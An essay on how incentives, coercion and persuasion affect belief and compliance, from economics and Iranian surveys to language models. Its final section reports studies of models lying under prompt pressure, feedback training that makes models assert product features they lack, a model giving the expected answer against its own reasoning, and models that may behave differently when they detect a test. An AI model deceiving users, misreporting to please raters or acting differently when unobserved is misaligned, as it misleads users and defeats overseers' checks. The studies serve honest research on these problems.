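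Some work is hard to measure even when the employer can watch the worker. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose a bridge inspector on a fixed salary is willing to work 40 hours a week and does not mind how he divides them. His employer asks him to spend 20 hours getting to as many bridges as possible and 20 hours examining them closely. Hurried visits are worth little, and so is a careful look at very few bridges, so let the value of his work be the hours spent on visits multiplied by the hours spent on close examination, or 400. The employer then offers a bonus for each bridge visited. The inspector now works 50 hours but spends 45 on visits and only 5 on close examination, so the value of his work falls to 225.

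Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important part of a job is hard to measure, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus for the parts that can be measured. For example, paying teachers according to test scores may draw effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. In a 2003 study of Chicago schools, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators tampered with test results in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that cheating increased when more depended on the scores.

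A fixed wage works only if the inspector is willing to do a decent job without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom's model assumes that people will do some work without extra pay, so their remedy for bad incentives relies on a motive that the incentives did not supply.

Someone must also enforce the rules against the enforcers. An owner facing a fine of 2,000 would pay an inspector almost that much not to report him. If supervisors catch 5% of corrupt inspectors, it takes a penalty of 40,000 to deter an inspector who cares only about money. A supervisor could then demand up to 40,000 for overlooking the bribe, and if he also has a 5% chance of being caught, deterring him would take a penalty of 800,000. Higher fines make the problem worse, because people will pay larger bribes to avoid them.

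### Compliance, identification and internalization

*Processes of Opinion Change* (Kelman, 1961) distinguishes three ways in which people accept influence, including compliance and internalization. In compliance, someone does or says what another person wants to get a reward or avoid a punishment, as when an official expresses only "correct" opinions to keep his job. In internalization, someone adopts an opinion because it fits his own values, as a patient might adopt an expert's advice after adapting it to his circumstances.

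Kelman added identification because some cases fitted neither description. Accounts of prisoners who had gone through "thought reform" in Communist China suggested that their beliefs had changed, but that the new beliefs remained separate from their other values and needed constant support from others. In identification, a person adopts opinions as part of a relationship or role that matters to his sense of who he is, as children do with their parents and recruits do with a profession. Kelman thought such people sincerely believe what they say, but express it only when acting in that role.

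Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, describes testing the theory in the 1950s. Black first-year college students heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. Depending on the interview, the speaker seemed to have power over rewards and punishments, to be attractive as someone to identify with, to be a credible authority, or to have none of these qualities. The students then completed three questionnaires about their opinions. The speaker would see their answers to the first. He would not see the other two, and only the second reminded the students of him.

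The powerful speaker's influence showed only when he would see the answers. The attractive speaker's influence lasted as long as something reminded the students of him, and the credible speaker's influence showed on all three questionnaires. The powerful speaker's result is close to what the separation claim predicts, because his power over rewards changed what students reported but apparently not what they thought. However, the experiment covered only one topic, each student heard only one interview, and Kelman warned that the three processes usually occur together outside the laboratory.

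Identification may be the most useful of the three for someone who has to govern. An inspector does not need to think that the law on river waste is wise, as long as he sees himself as the kind of officer who does not take bribes, even when his supervisor is out of the room.

### Officials who accept the rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about whole legal systems in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He was criticizing the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who had defined laws as a sovereign's commands backed by threats. Hart thought this definition made the state a gunman on a larger scale. A bank clerk who handed over money at gunpoint was obliged to do it, but nobody would say that he had an obligation to.

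Hart thought Austin had missed the internal point of view. People who take this view of a rule treat it as a standard for guiding what they do and for criticizing themselves and others when they break it. Someone with only an external point of view sees the rule as a sign of what will probably happen to him. To him, a red light means that drivers who go through it tend to get fined.

Hart thought that a legal system requires only its officials to take the internal view of the rules that determine what counts as law and how to apply it. Ordinary citizens can obey for any reason, including fear. He added that a society in which only officials accepted the rules might be "deplorably sheeplike", and that the sheep might end up in the slaughterhouse.

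This offers a way to end the chain of penalties for inspectors, supervisors and their supervisors, because people at some level of the hierarchy apply the rules without being threatened. Hart said that officials need not think the rules morally right, and might accept them out of long-term self-interest, habit or a wish to do as others do. Such officials resemble Cohen's attorney, who reasons from the premise that her client is innocent without believing it. On Hart's account, a government needs more than incentives, but it may not need its officials to believe sincerely that its laws are good.

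### Tyler on legitimacy

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke laws against things like speeding, littering and shoplifting, how likely they thought they were to be caught, and whether they thought the law and the police deserved obedience. People said they broke fewer laws if they thought the authorities were legitimate or if they thought the offenses were wrong. The perceived risk of punishment mattered less. People's views of legitimacy depended largely on whether they thought the police and courts treated people fairly, and less on whether they had won or lost their own cases.

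In terms of the compliance condition, Tyler found that c influences obedience more than q × F does. But he measured both opinions and obedience by what people said about themselves, which weakens his evidence. Someone who likes to appear respectable may claim both to respect the police and never to speed. People who often break the law may also come to resent the police as a result. In *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research and concluded that it had not shown that fairer treatment by the police causes people to obey the law more.

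A later trial supports Tyler's recommendations more than his explanation. David Weisburd and colleagues reported in 2022 on an experiment at 120 high-crime locations in three American cities, where some officers had intensive training in treating people fairly. Reported crime was about 14% lower at their locations than at those with ordinary patrols, and residents were less likely to think that the police harassed people. But residents did not see the police as significantly more legitimate. Fair treatment may reduce crime for some other reason, or the residents who answered the survey may not have been the people whose behavior changed.

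### Hidden opinion and sudden revolt

Defenders of incentives can reply to Hart that officials could all watch one another, so that each enforces the law because the others would punish her if she did not. No one at the top would then have to be virtuous, but the arrangement would last only as long as people expected it to. Kaushik Basu argues in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018) that laws work in roughly this way, by changing what people expect others to do.

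The economist Timur Kuran has studied what happens when that expectation fails. He uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting one's wishes under social pressure. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he supposed that each person will oppose the government openly once a large enough share of the population is already doing so. In one of his examples, ten people have these thresholds, in percent:

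0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

In a population of ten, one person protests whatever the others do. Nobody else will join until 20% are protesting, so the protest stays at one person. Suppose an unpleasant encounter with an official lowers the second person's threshold from 20% to 10%. She joins, which brings the protest to 20%. That is enough for the third person, whose joining is enough for the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Almost nobody's opinion has changed, and a pollster the day before would have found a society that looked content.

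Limits on enforcement add to the effect. If police can arrest 50 people a day, 100 protesters each face a 50% risk of arrest that day, but 100,000 protesters each face a risk of only 0.05%.

Kuran applied the theory to the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe. In a survey of East Germans a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76% said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5% said they had expected it. This fits a society in which people had hidden their opinions even from one another. But as Kuran admitted, the theory explains revolts much better than it predicts them, because nobody can observe the thresholds beforehand. A successful revolt also gives former supporters a reason to say they had always opposed the government, so opposition can look greater in hindsight than it was.

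### Iran after 1979

Another of Kuran's examples was the revolution of 1978 and 1979 that overthrew the shah of Iran. The new Islamic Republic required women to cover their hair, banned alcohol, censored books and films, and placed a Shia cleric above the elected government. Cavedon, in *Iran Learns Locke the Hard Way*, argues that the result confirms Locke, since compulsion has produced hypocrisy and resentment and made Iranians less religious.

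The best-known evidence comes from a June 2020 survey by GAMAAN, a research foundation in the Netherlands. *Iranians' Attitudes Toward Religion* (Maleki and Tamimi Arab, 2020) reports that only 32% of respondents identified as Shia Muslims and 47% said they had gone from being religious to non-religious. Cavedon mistakenly cites the 47% as the share who call themselves nonreligious. In the same survey, 78% said they believed in God.

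GAMAAN chose an anonymous online survey because Iranians who fear the state may hide their opinions from an interviewer. It spread the questionnaire through social media, and people passed it on. More than 50,000 took part, of whom 39,981 were adults in Iran who gave usable answers. These respondents were not much like the survey's target population, literate Iranians over 19.

| | People who answered | After weighting | Population |
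|---|---|---|---|
| Has a university education | 85.4% | 28% | 27.7% |
| Lives in Tehran province | 40.7% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Lives in a rural area | 3.5% | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| Voted for a conservative candidate in 2017 | 4.0% | 26.2% | 28.8% |

Weighting corrects for this by counting some people's answers more than others'. About 1,600 conservative voters had to represent more than a quarter of the population, so each of their answers counted about six and a half times as much as it would have without weighting. After weighting, the sample was only as informative as a random sample of 1,911 people.

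Which conservative voters responded matters more than the loss of precision. Weighting assumes that those who answered an anonymous religion questionnaire from abroad have the same views as those who did not. Maleki and Tamimi Arab acknowledge that such surveys tend to attract people who are interested in the topic or think like the organizers, and they tried to limit this by also sharing the survey through pro-government networks. They got nearly the same results from a matched sample of 2,000 of their respondents, but because that sample came from the same volunteers, it cannot show how volunteers differ from everyone else.

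Nearly 8% of the weighted sample identified as followers of Zoroastrianism, Iran's main religion before Islam. Christianity Today points out that this would mean millions of people, whereas the 2011 census counted 25,000. *Survey Zoroastrians* (Stausberg, Tamimi Arab and Maleki, 2023), written by two GAMAAN researchers and a colleague, interprets these answers as a way of "performing alternative identity aspirations" connected with nationalism. Anonymity may have removed people's fear of the state and left them free to use their answers to express opposition to it, much as American partisans use surveys to support their side.

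For such reasons, Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* used the Iranian census, in which more than 99% of residents are identified as Muslim. Pew also noted that no other organization had replicated GAMAAN's findings and that GAMAAN had no surveys from around 2010 to compare them with. But the census records how people formally identify themselves to a government that punishes leaving Islam, so it is a poor measure of sincere belief.

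A survey by the Iranian government is more useful, because fear should bias it the other way. The government kept the results secret, but someone leaked the chapter on religion in February 2024. Alfoneh reports in *Iran* that interviewers spoke in person to 15,878 randomly chosen adults. Only 10.1% called themselves nonreligious, and 22.2% said they never prayed, compared with about 60% in GAMAAN's survey. Yet 72.9% agreed that religion must be separate from the state, up from 30.7% in the government's 2015 survey. In GAMAAN's survey, 68% wanted to keep religious rules out of legislation.

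The two surveys disagree widely about personal faith but nearly agree about religious government. Their likely biases run in opposite directions, so the finding about religious government is more reliable. A frightened person would probably not tell a government interviewer that the state should not be religious unless she meant it. Some of the increase since 2015 could still come from people becoming more willing to express this view.

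Telephone surveys from the University of Maryland suggest more support for the political system. *Do Iranians Overwhelmingly Oppose the Regime?* (Carl, 2026) reports that 80% of respondents in 2024 rejected replacing the Islamic Republic with another form of government. The share who expected the system to change was only slightly higher in a list experiment, which hides individual answers. But people can expect change without wanting it, so this result is weak evidence about hidden opposition.

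The Maryland researchers defend their polls in CISSM's *Methodological Note to "Trump's Regime Change Fantasies Never Stood a Chance"* (2026). In each of three surveys in 2019, over 94% of respondents contradicted the government on at least one question. This shows that most people were not reciting official positions, but they may still have hidden their views on the most dangerous questions, since someone can criticize the government on a safe subject and keep quiet about replacing it. Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, finds it implausible that 79% of the people reached in one such poll agreed to take part.

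Even if religious belief in Iran has declined a good deal, compulsion may not be the main cause. Alfoneh notes that the share of people calling themselves "not religious" in ten Arab countries also rose from 8% to 13% between 2013 and 2018–19. Nobody can observe an Iran with the same growth in cities, universities and internet access but no religious police.

The evidence counts against a confident version of Proast's argument. The Islamic Republic controlled schools and broadcasting as well as imposing penalties, so its influence should have been strongest on people who grew up under it. According to GAMAAN's *Iranians' Attitudes Toward Religion* (2020), 51.8% of respondents in their twenties said they had stopped being religious, compared with 41.1% of those aged 50 or over. Young people drift from religion in many countries, but four decades of official teaching evidently did not prevent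 it in Iran.

The record on conduct is mixed. About 35% of GAMAAN's respondents said they drank alcohol despite the ban, and 9% said they did not drink because they could not find or afford alcohol. If the sample is roughly right, the ban's effect on supply stopped only about one in five of those who would otherwise drink, although fear of punishment may have stopped others who simply said they did not drink. But the state suppressed mass protests in 2022 and again, with thousands of deaths, in the following years, and it was still governing in October 2026, seven months after American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A government can apparently survive for a long time without much agreement from its citizens if its enforcers stay loyal and it is willing to kill.

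### How long persuasion lasts

It would be unfair to fault incentives for lacking lasting effects when persuasion often lacks them too. In *How to Change People's Beliefs?*, Fârte (2016) argues on philosophical grounds that the effects of coercion on belief tend to disappear once the force stops, while persuasion by evidence produces lasting beliefs. Empirical studies give less support for the power of persuasion. The Fox News viewers who watched CNN seemed to return to their old opinions within two months. In a 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments, Kalla and Broockman estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections.

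Some efforts to change beliefs do better. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Some then had a short written conversation with a chatbot, which answered those reasons with evidence. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later, though most still gave the theory some credence. People's intentions also changed, such as whether they would argue with others who held the theory, but the researchers did not observe whether they acted on them.

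Intentions are an uncertain guide to behavior. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had all changed what people intended to do, for example about exercise or condom use. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average and behavior by 0.36. The average treated person therefore ranked above about 75% of untreated people in intention, but above only about 64% in behavior. A new belief must usually change an intention before it changes conduct, so some of its effect may also be lost between belief and intention.

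Replacing penalties with persuasion can fail if the effect fades. Suppose a campaign about river pollution raises the weight of the factory owner's conscience from 0 to 80, and the government cuts the fine from 2,000 to 400. If half the effect fades, deterring her takes a fine of 1,200, so she will start dumping again. The campaign may also convince only some owners, in which case the government still needs the higher fine for the rest. The great advantage of persuasion is that whatever part of it lasts also works at night, when no one is watching.

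### When to pay and when to persuade

Economists have mostly studied payment and persuasion separately. Luo (2025), in *Paying and Persuading*, asks how someone who can do both should combine them. In the model, a sender knows something that matters to a receiver, who chooses what to do. The sender decides what to reveal and can also pay the receiver for certain actions, at a cost of k per unit of benefit to the receiver. The receiver knows the sender's policy and draws correct conclusions from what he hears, so the sender can persuade him only by choosing what to disclose, not by deceiving him.

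Luo's main example is Uber, which can vary both what drivers earn and how much it tells them about a trip before they accept it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all rides are good and worth 2 to a driver, while the other half are bad and cost him 3. The platform earns 4 from any ride he accepts. If he can't tell which kind a ride is, he expects to lose 0.5 on it, so he refuses. The platform has several ways to get him to accept.

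| Policy | Share of rides accepted | Platform's gain per ride if k = 1 | Platform's gain per ride if k = 2 | Driver's gain per ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal nothing, pay 0.5 for every ride | All | 3.50 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Recommend every good ride and two-thirds of bad ones, pay nothing | 5/6 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Reveal everything, pay nothing | 1/2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Reveal everything, pay 3 for each bad ride | All | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1 |

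Under the second policy, the driver knows that a recommended ride has only a 60% chance of being good, which is just enough for him to accept it. In a single round, the platform does better by paying when k is below 4/3 and by persuading when k is above it. A sender who can pay at almost no cost can get whatever she wants, while one who finds payment extremely expensive has to rely on information.

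When the sender and the driver deal with each other repeatedly, the sender can use future information as a reward. The driver may take a doubtful ride today if that earns him the right to see every trip's details later. Luo proves that there is always a best plan in which the sender pays only after committing to reveal everything from then on. In one version, the plan resembles a loyalty program in which new drivers see selective information, while promoted drivers see everything and are paid for rides they would otherwise refuse.

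This holds even though information is not free. In the table with k = 1, telling the driver everything without paying him gives him a gain of 1 but costs the platform 1.50, because he starts refusing bad rides. If the platform also pays him to take those rides, he gains the same amount and the platform loses only 1, as it would if it simply handed him the money. Combining information with payment is therefore never worse than payment alone, and it can be better when the platform also benefits from the driver knowing more. Luo shows only that one best plan has this form, and in some cases other plans do equally well.

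The theory covers a narrow kind of disagreement. Luo's receiver wants to know what is good for him, and information changes his estimate of that, but it does not change what he values or give him a conscience. Once he knows everything, any remaining conflict is therefore one of interests, which the sender can settle only by paying him. The sender must also be able to commit to a policy that the receiver trusts, and many governments cannot.

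Luo also assumes that the sender always sees what the receiver does. That assumption fails for the factory owner, who can dump waste unseen at night, and relaxing it seems to favor persuasion further. Paying her not to dump is useless if nobody can tell whether she has. But if she learns that the waste is seeping into her own well, she has a reason to stop even when nobody is watching.

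## Rewards, reasons and beliefs in language models

Companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly by rewarding some answers over others. The models produce far more answers than anyone can check, so the companies can't catch every bad one. It is hard to tell whether the rewards change only the answers or also whatever in the model works like a belief.

### Offers in a prompt and rewards in training

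A language model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict how a text will continue. Developers first fit the weights to a vast amount of writing, then adjust them so the model gives useful answers. A prompt is the text someone gives the finished model to respond to.

"Incentive" can mean two different things here. One is a threat or reward described in a prompt. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) assembled 101 scenarios in which an AI agent faces a threat. For example, a rival might threaten to spend $100 on hostile advertising unless the agent's owner leaves a local market. Much like a threat to a person, this can affect the model's answer, but it doesn't change the model's weights or carry over to a new conversation.

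The other is a reward in training. The model produces answers, a person or another program scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody has to tell the model about the scores. In the simplest case there are two possible answers, one flattering and one frank, and the model gives the flattering one with probability p. If the flattering answer earns R₁ and the frank one R₂, a step of training changes the log-odds of flattery, ln(p/(1 − p)), on average by

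η × p(1 − p) × (R₁ − R₂)

where η sets the size of the step. If p is 0.2, η is 1, and only flattery earns a reward, of 1, the log-odds rise by 0.16 and p rises to about 0.23. Enough steps will bring p close to 1.

This rule refers only to answers and scores. Suppose a shop's model tells customers that a camera is waterproof whenever its internal estimate of the probability that this is true exceeds some threshold. Training could make the claim more common by lowering the threshold or raising the estimate, and both would earn the same reward. Lowering the threshold may be the easier change if accurate estimates help the model earn rewards on other tasks, but this would have to be measured.

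Training is therefore more like conditioning than like offering a bonus. In Hieronymi's terms, a reward might cause a model's belief without being the model's reason for it. That would count against the practical version of the separation claim, but not against the direct version as she would defend it.

### What counts as a model's belief

Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes a dispositional view, on which a model believes a claim if it consistently asserts that claim when asked directly. *Are language models rational?* (2024) objects that a model can store the information that Paris is the capital of France without believing it.

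Other researchers look for signals inside the model that mark statements as true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling such a signal belief-like. Roughly, the signal should usually be right (accuracy), fit with other such signals (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and affect what the model does (use).

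A third approach infers beliefs from actions, much as economists infer credences from bets. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models on up to 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each case came with 16 questions. Some asked how likely the event was, and others asked for a decision, often with stated payoffs.

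Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number for each case, representing a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to questions they had held back. One kind of question offered a bet that would gain r points if the event was real and lose one point otherwise. Such a bet is worth taking when the degree of belief is above 1/(r + 1), which is a third if r is 2 and 5% if r is 19. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

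GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models whose thresholds were compared, changed its decision at a credence close to the one the payoffs implied. As the separation claim predicts, the payoffs moved the threshold for acting, as the bonus did for the engineer, while one underlying estimate still accounted for the answers. The weaker models often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in terms of how bad each error would be.

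However, the models had nothing to gain from the points, just as a student who works out the engineer's best choice in an exam has no reason to hope that the bridge is safe. The prompts stated the payoffs as part of the task, so the result may show only that capable models follow instructions about payoffs.

It is also unclear whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation with it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for probabilities after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. A prompt could therefore change a belief within one conversation without changing what the model would answer in the next.

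### Answers under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues' *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) is the best-known test of whether models contradict themselves under pressure. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently to neutral questions. For each of about 1,500 examples, the researchers asked a neutral question three times, and if it was a yes-or-no question, they added two related questions as a check. A separate prompt put the model in a situation where a falsehood would be useful, such as writing a press statement for someone with something to hide. The researchers counted the model's response to this prompt as a lie if it contradicted the neutral answer.

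Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and listed lie rates for ten of them, from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases. Models trained with more computing power gave more accurate answers to neutral prompts but were no more honest under pressure. Instructing one small model to be honest raised its honesty score by about 12 points, much as appeals for accuracy made some survey answers less partisan.

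Scale AI's *MASK* ranking tested models on 500 unpublished examples. It was last updated in September 2025, so its figures are now dated. The best model avoided lying 96% of the time, while some others lied in about half of cases. A high score does not mean that a model nearly always stated its belief, because the score also counts evasive answers and cases where the model had no consistent belief as not lying. These made up roughly 25 to 35% of responses.

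The benchmark shows that pressure in a prompt can change what a model reports, but it was not designed to show whether pressure changes what the model believes. Ren and colleagues measured belief in separate conversations, without the pressure. They also excluded prompts that claimed to offer new evidence, because these might reasonably change a model's beliefs. Excluding them makes lies easier to identify but leaves out one of the main ways incentives affect people's beliefs.

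A follow-up test comes closer to showing what GPT-4o believed. After it had answered under pressure, the researchers asked it whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases they had classed as clearly honest or dishonest. If the pressure had convinced GPT-4o of the falsehoods, it should have denied lying more often. A general tendency to confess would not explain the result well either, because the comparison included honest answers.

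### Claims and estimates after feedback training

The clearest evidence about rewards in training comes from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that rewards answers people rate highly. In a simulated shop, a customer wanted a product with a certain feature. The researchers controlled what the model knew about whether the cheapest product had that feature, then recorded how often the model claimed it did.

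| What the model knew about the feature | Positive claims before training | Positive claims after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama-3-8b. Customer satisfaction also rose, with over 80% of answers getting the top rating after training.

To see whether the model's estimates had changed as well, Liang and colleagues gave it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. They then calculated an index of indifference to truth,

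1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's estimates and its claims. The index is 0 if the claims follow the estimates perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. It rose by about 0.29 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model mostly kept track of the truth but became less committed to reporting it.

The index alone cannot establish this, because it would rise whether or not the estimates had also changed. Better evidence is that the trained models made claims more often at a given estimate, especially when the estimate was low, as we would expect if training had lowered the threshold for making a claim.

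A multiple-choice answer is still a kind of report. The training rewarded conversational answers and may not have affected how the model handled multiple-choice questions. The models were also small, and Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities weaker models gave when asked directly were a poor guide to the degrees of belief that best predicted those models' decisions. So the result fits the separation claim but does not settle whether rewards leave a model's beliefs unchanged. Anthropic reported in 2026 that one of its much more capable Claude models had, during training, given the expected answer instead of the one it had judged right in its reasoning.

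### When a trained statement may be a belief

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, explains why such cases are hard to interpret. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe the claim, or might have learned the response as a reflex. In models that other teams had trained to deceive, the researchers found little evidence of the beliefs the models were supposed to be hiding.

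Researchers trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed a belief that their answers denied. Some of these models assumed that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. When a user asked one of them to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms. On new tasks of this kind, models built on the more recent of two base models acted on the assumed gender 78% of the time on average, which a habit of giving one particular answer would not explain.

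The researchers then tested several lie detectors. Three used signals from inside the model or the probabilities of its answers. Their median accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, where 0.5 is chance, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 for models that had learned to deceive in training. Another AI model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief. Checking whether reasoning reveals a belief is itself a form of lie detection, so the method is somewhat circular. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

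Training can also change more than the statements it covers. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each version learned from about 340 replies, written as if by someone who held one of six beliefs about themselves, such as that they were incapable or capable. The replies rarely named the belief.

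The researchers then asked the models about matters the training had not covered, including how they would cope with a problem and why an event had happened. Each question offered six answers, one for each belief. Before training, the models chose a given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief between 31 and 41% of the time. Training on neutral replies did not have this effect.

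The models' behavior changed too. In tests on three of the ten models, the "incapable" and "capable" versions did about equally well on factual questions when they had to answer. But when "I don't know" was an option, the "incapable" versions chose it about three to six times as often as the "capable" ones on questions that both could answer correctly. Training had apparently changed the models' beliefs about themselves, which led them to withhold facts they still had.

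This seems to conflict with the shop experiment, but the two differ. Wu and colleagues trained their models to imitate written replies, without rewarding them. The shop's model often had the facts about a product in front of it, whereas nothing in Wu and colleagues' prompts settled whether a model was capable. Beliefs may be easier to shift when there is little outside evidence about them, as with the students who turned pegs for an hour. However, the models' judgments about other people shifted about as much as their judgments about themselves.

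Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses and make no claim about experience. They did not test how the new patterns held up against contrary evidence, and the shift was smaller when they gave the models a different role. Describing the belief in a prompt also reproduced most of the changes in behavior. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that training a model on statements changes only what it says.

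### Giving a model reasons

Instead of rewarding answers, researchers can argue with the model. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas, safety and politics, then asked again after the models had debated, heard arguments meant to persuade them, read or done research. They measured behavior separately, by giving the model a task in which its choice implied a position. For example, a model that had expressed support for veganism might then have to choose a restaurant.

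| Model and activity | Stated beliefs that changed | Behavior that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5, persuasion with information | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

Statements and behavior tended to change together, but measuring one was not a reliable substitute for measuring the other. In debate, GPT-5's statements changed more than its behavior, while Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern. In longer conversations, stated beliefs settled early but behavior kept changing.

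The models were probably not responding only to good reasons. Appeals to the views of prominent people changed 64.4% of GPT-5's stated beliefs, not much less than information did. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) also found that the positions of some small models are unstable. One model changed its stated position and kept the new one in 63 to 69% of trials with a persuasive tactic, compared with 52% of trials without one.

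Jeong and colleagues then gave AI agents work unrelated to the persuasion they had received. Agents doing web research took 56% longer and visited 16% more sites than in a baseline condition. How easily an agent changed its stated position did not reliably predict how much its later work changed. The researchers had chosen arguments with no bearing on the tasks, so accepting a reason is unlikely to explain the change in the agents' work.

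Arguments in a conversation don't change a model's weights, so a developer who wants reasons to have a lasting effect has to include them in training. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI describes reorganizing its public guidelines for model behavior around five values, including honesty and human agency. It made the change because it thinks more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to train models to understand why the principles matter.

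This is an intention, and none of the experiments above tested it. They show that arguments can change a model's answers and choices within a conversation, and that training on one kind of statement can affect others, but not that a model trained on the reasons for a rule will follow it more reliably than one trained on the rule alone. A fair test would be to train two copies of a model on the same rules, give only one of them the reasons, and compare the two in situations that were not in their training.

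How developers present the reasons might matter. In one of Wu and colleagues' models, the trained belief shifted other answers by 22 points when the sentences appeared as the model's own replies, but by only 11 when they appeared as examples on a worksheet. If reasons work similarly, a model may learn more from giving them than from reading them, though it may just learn to recite them.

To learn whether a model has internalized a rule or merely complies with it, researchers need to see what it does when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Cooney and colleagues list models' awareness of being evaluated as one of the obstacles to showing what models believe. A model that recognizes a test could follow its rules there and break them elsewhere, as Volkswagen's cars did with emissions limits.
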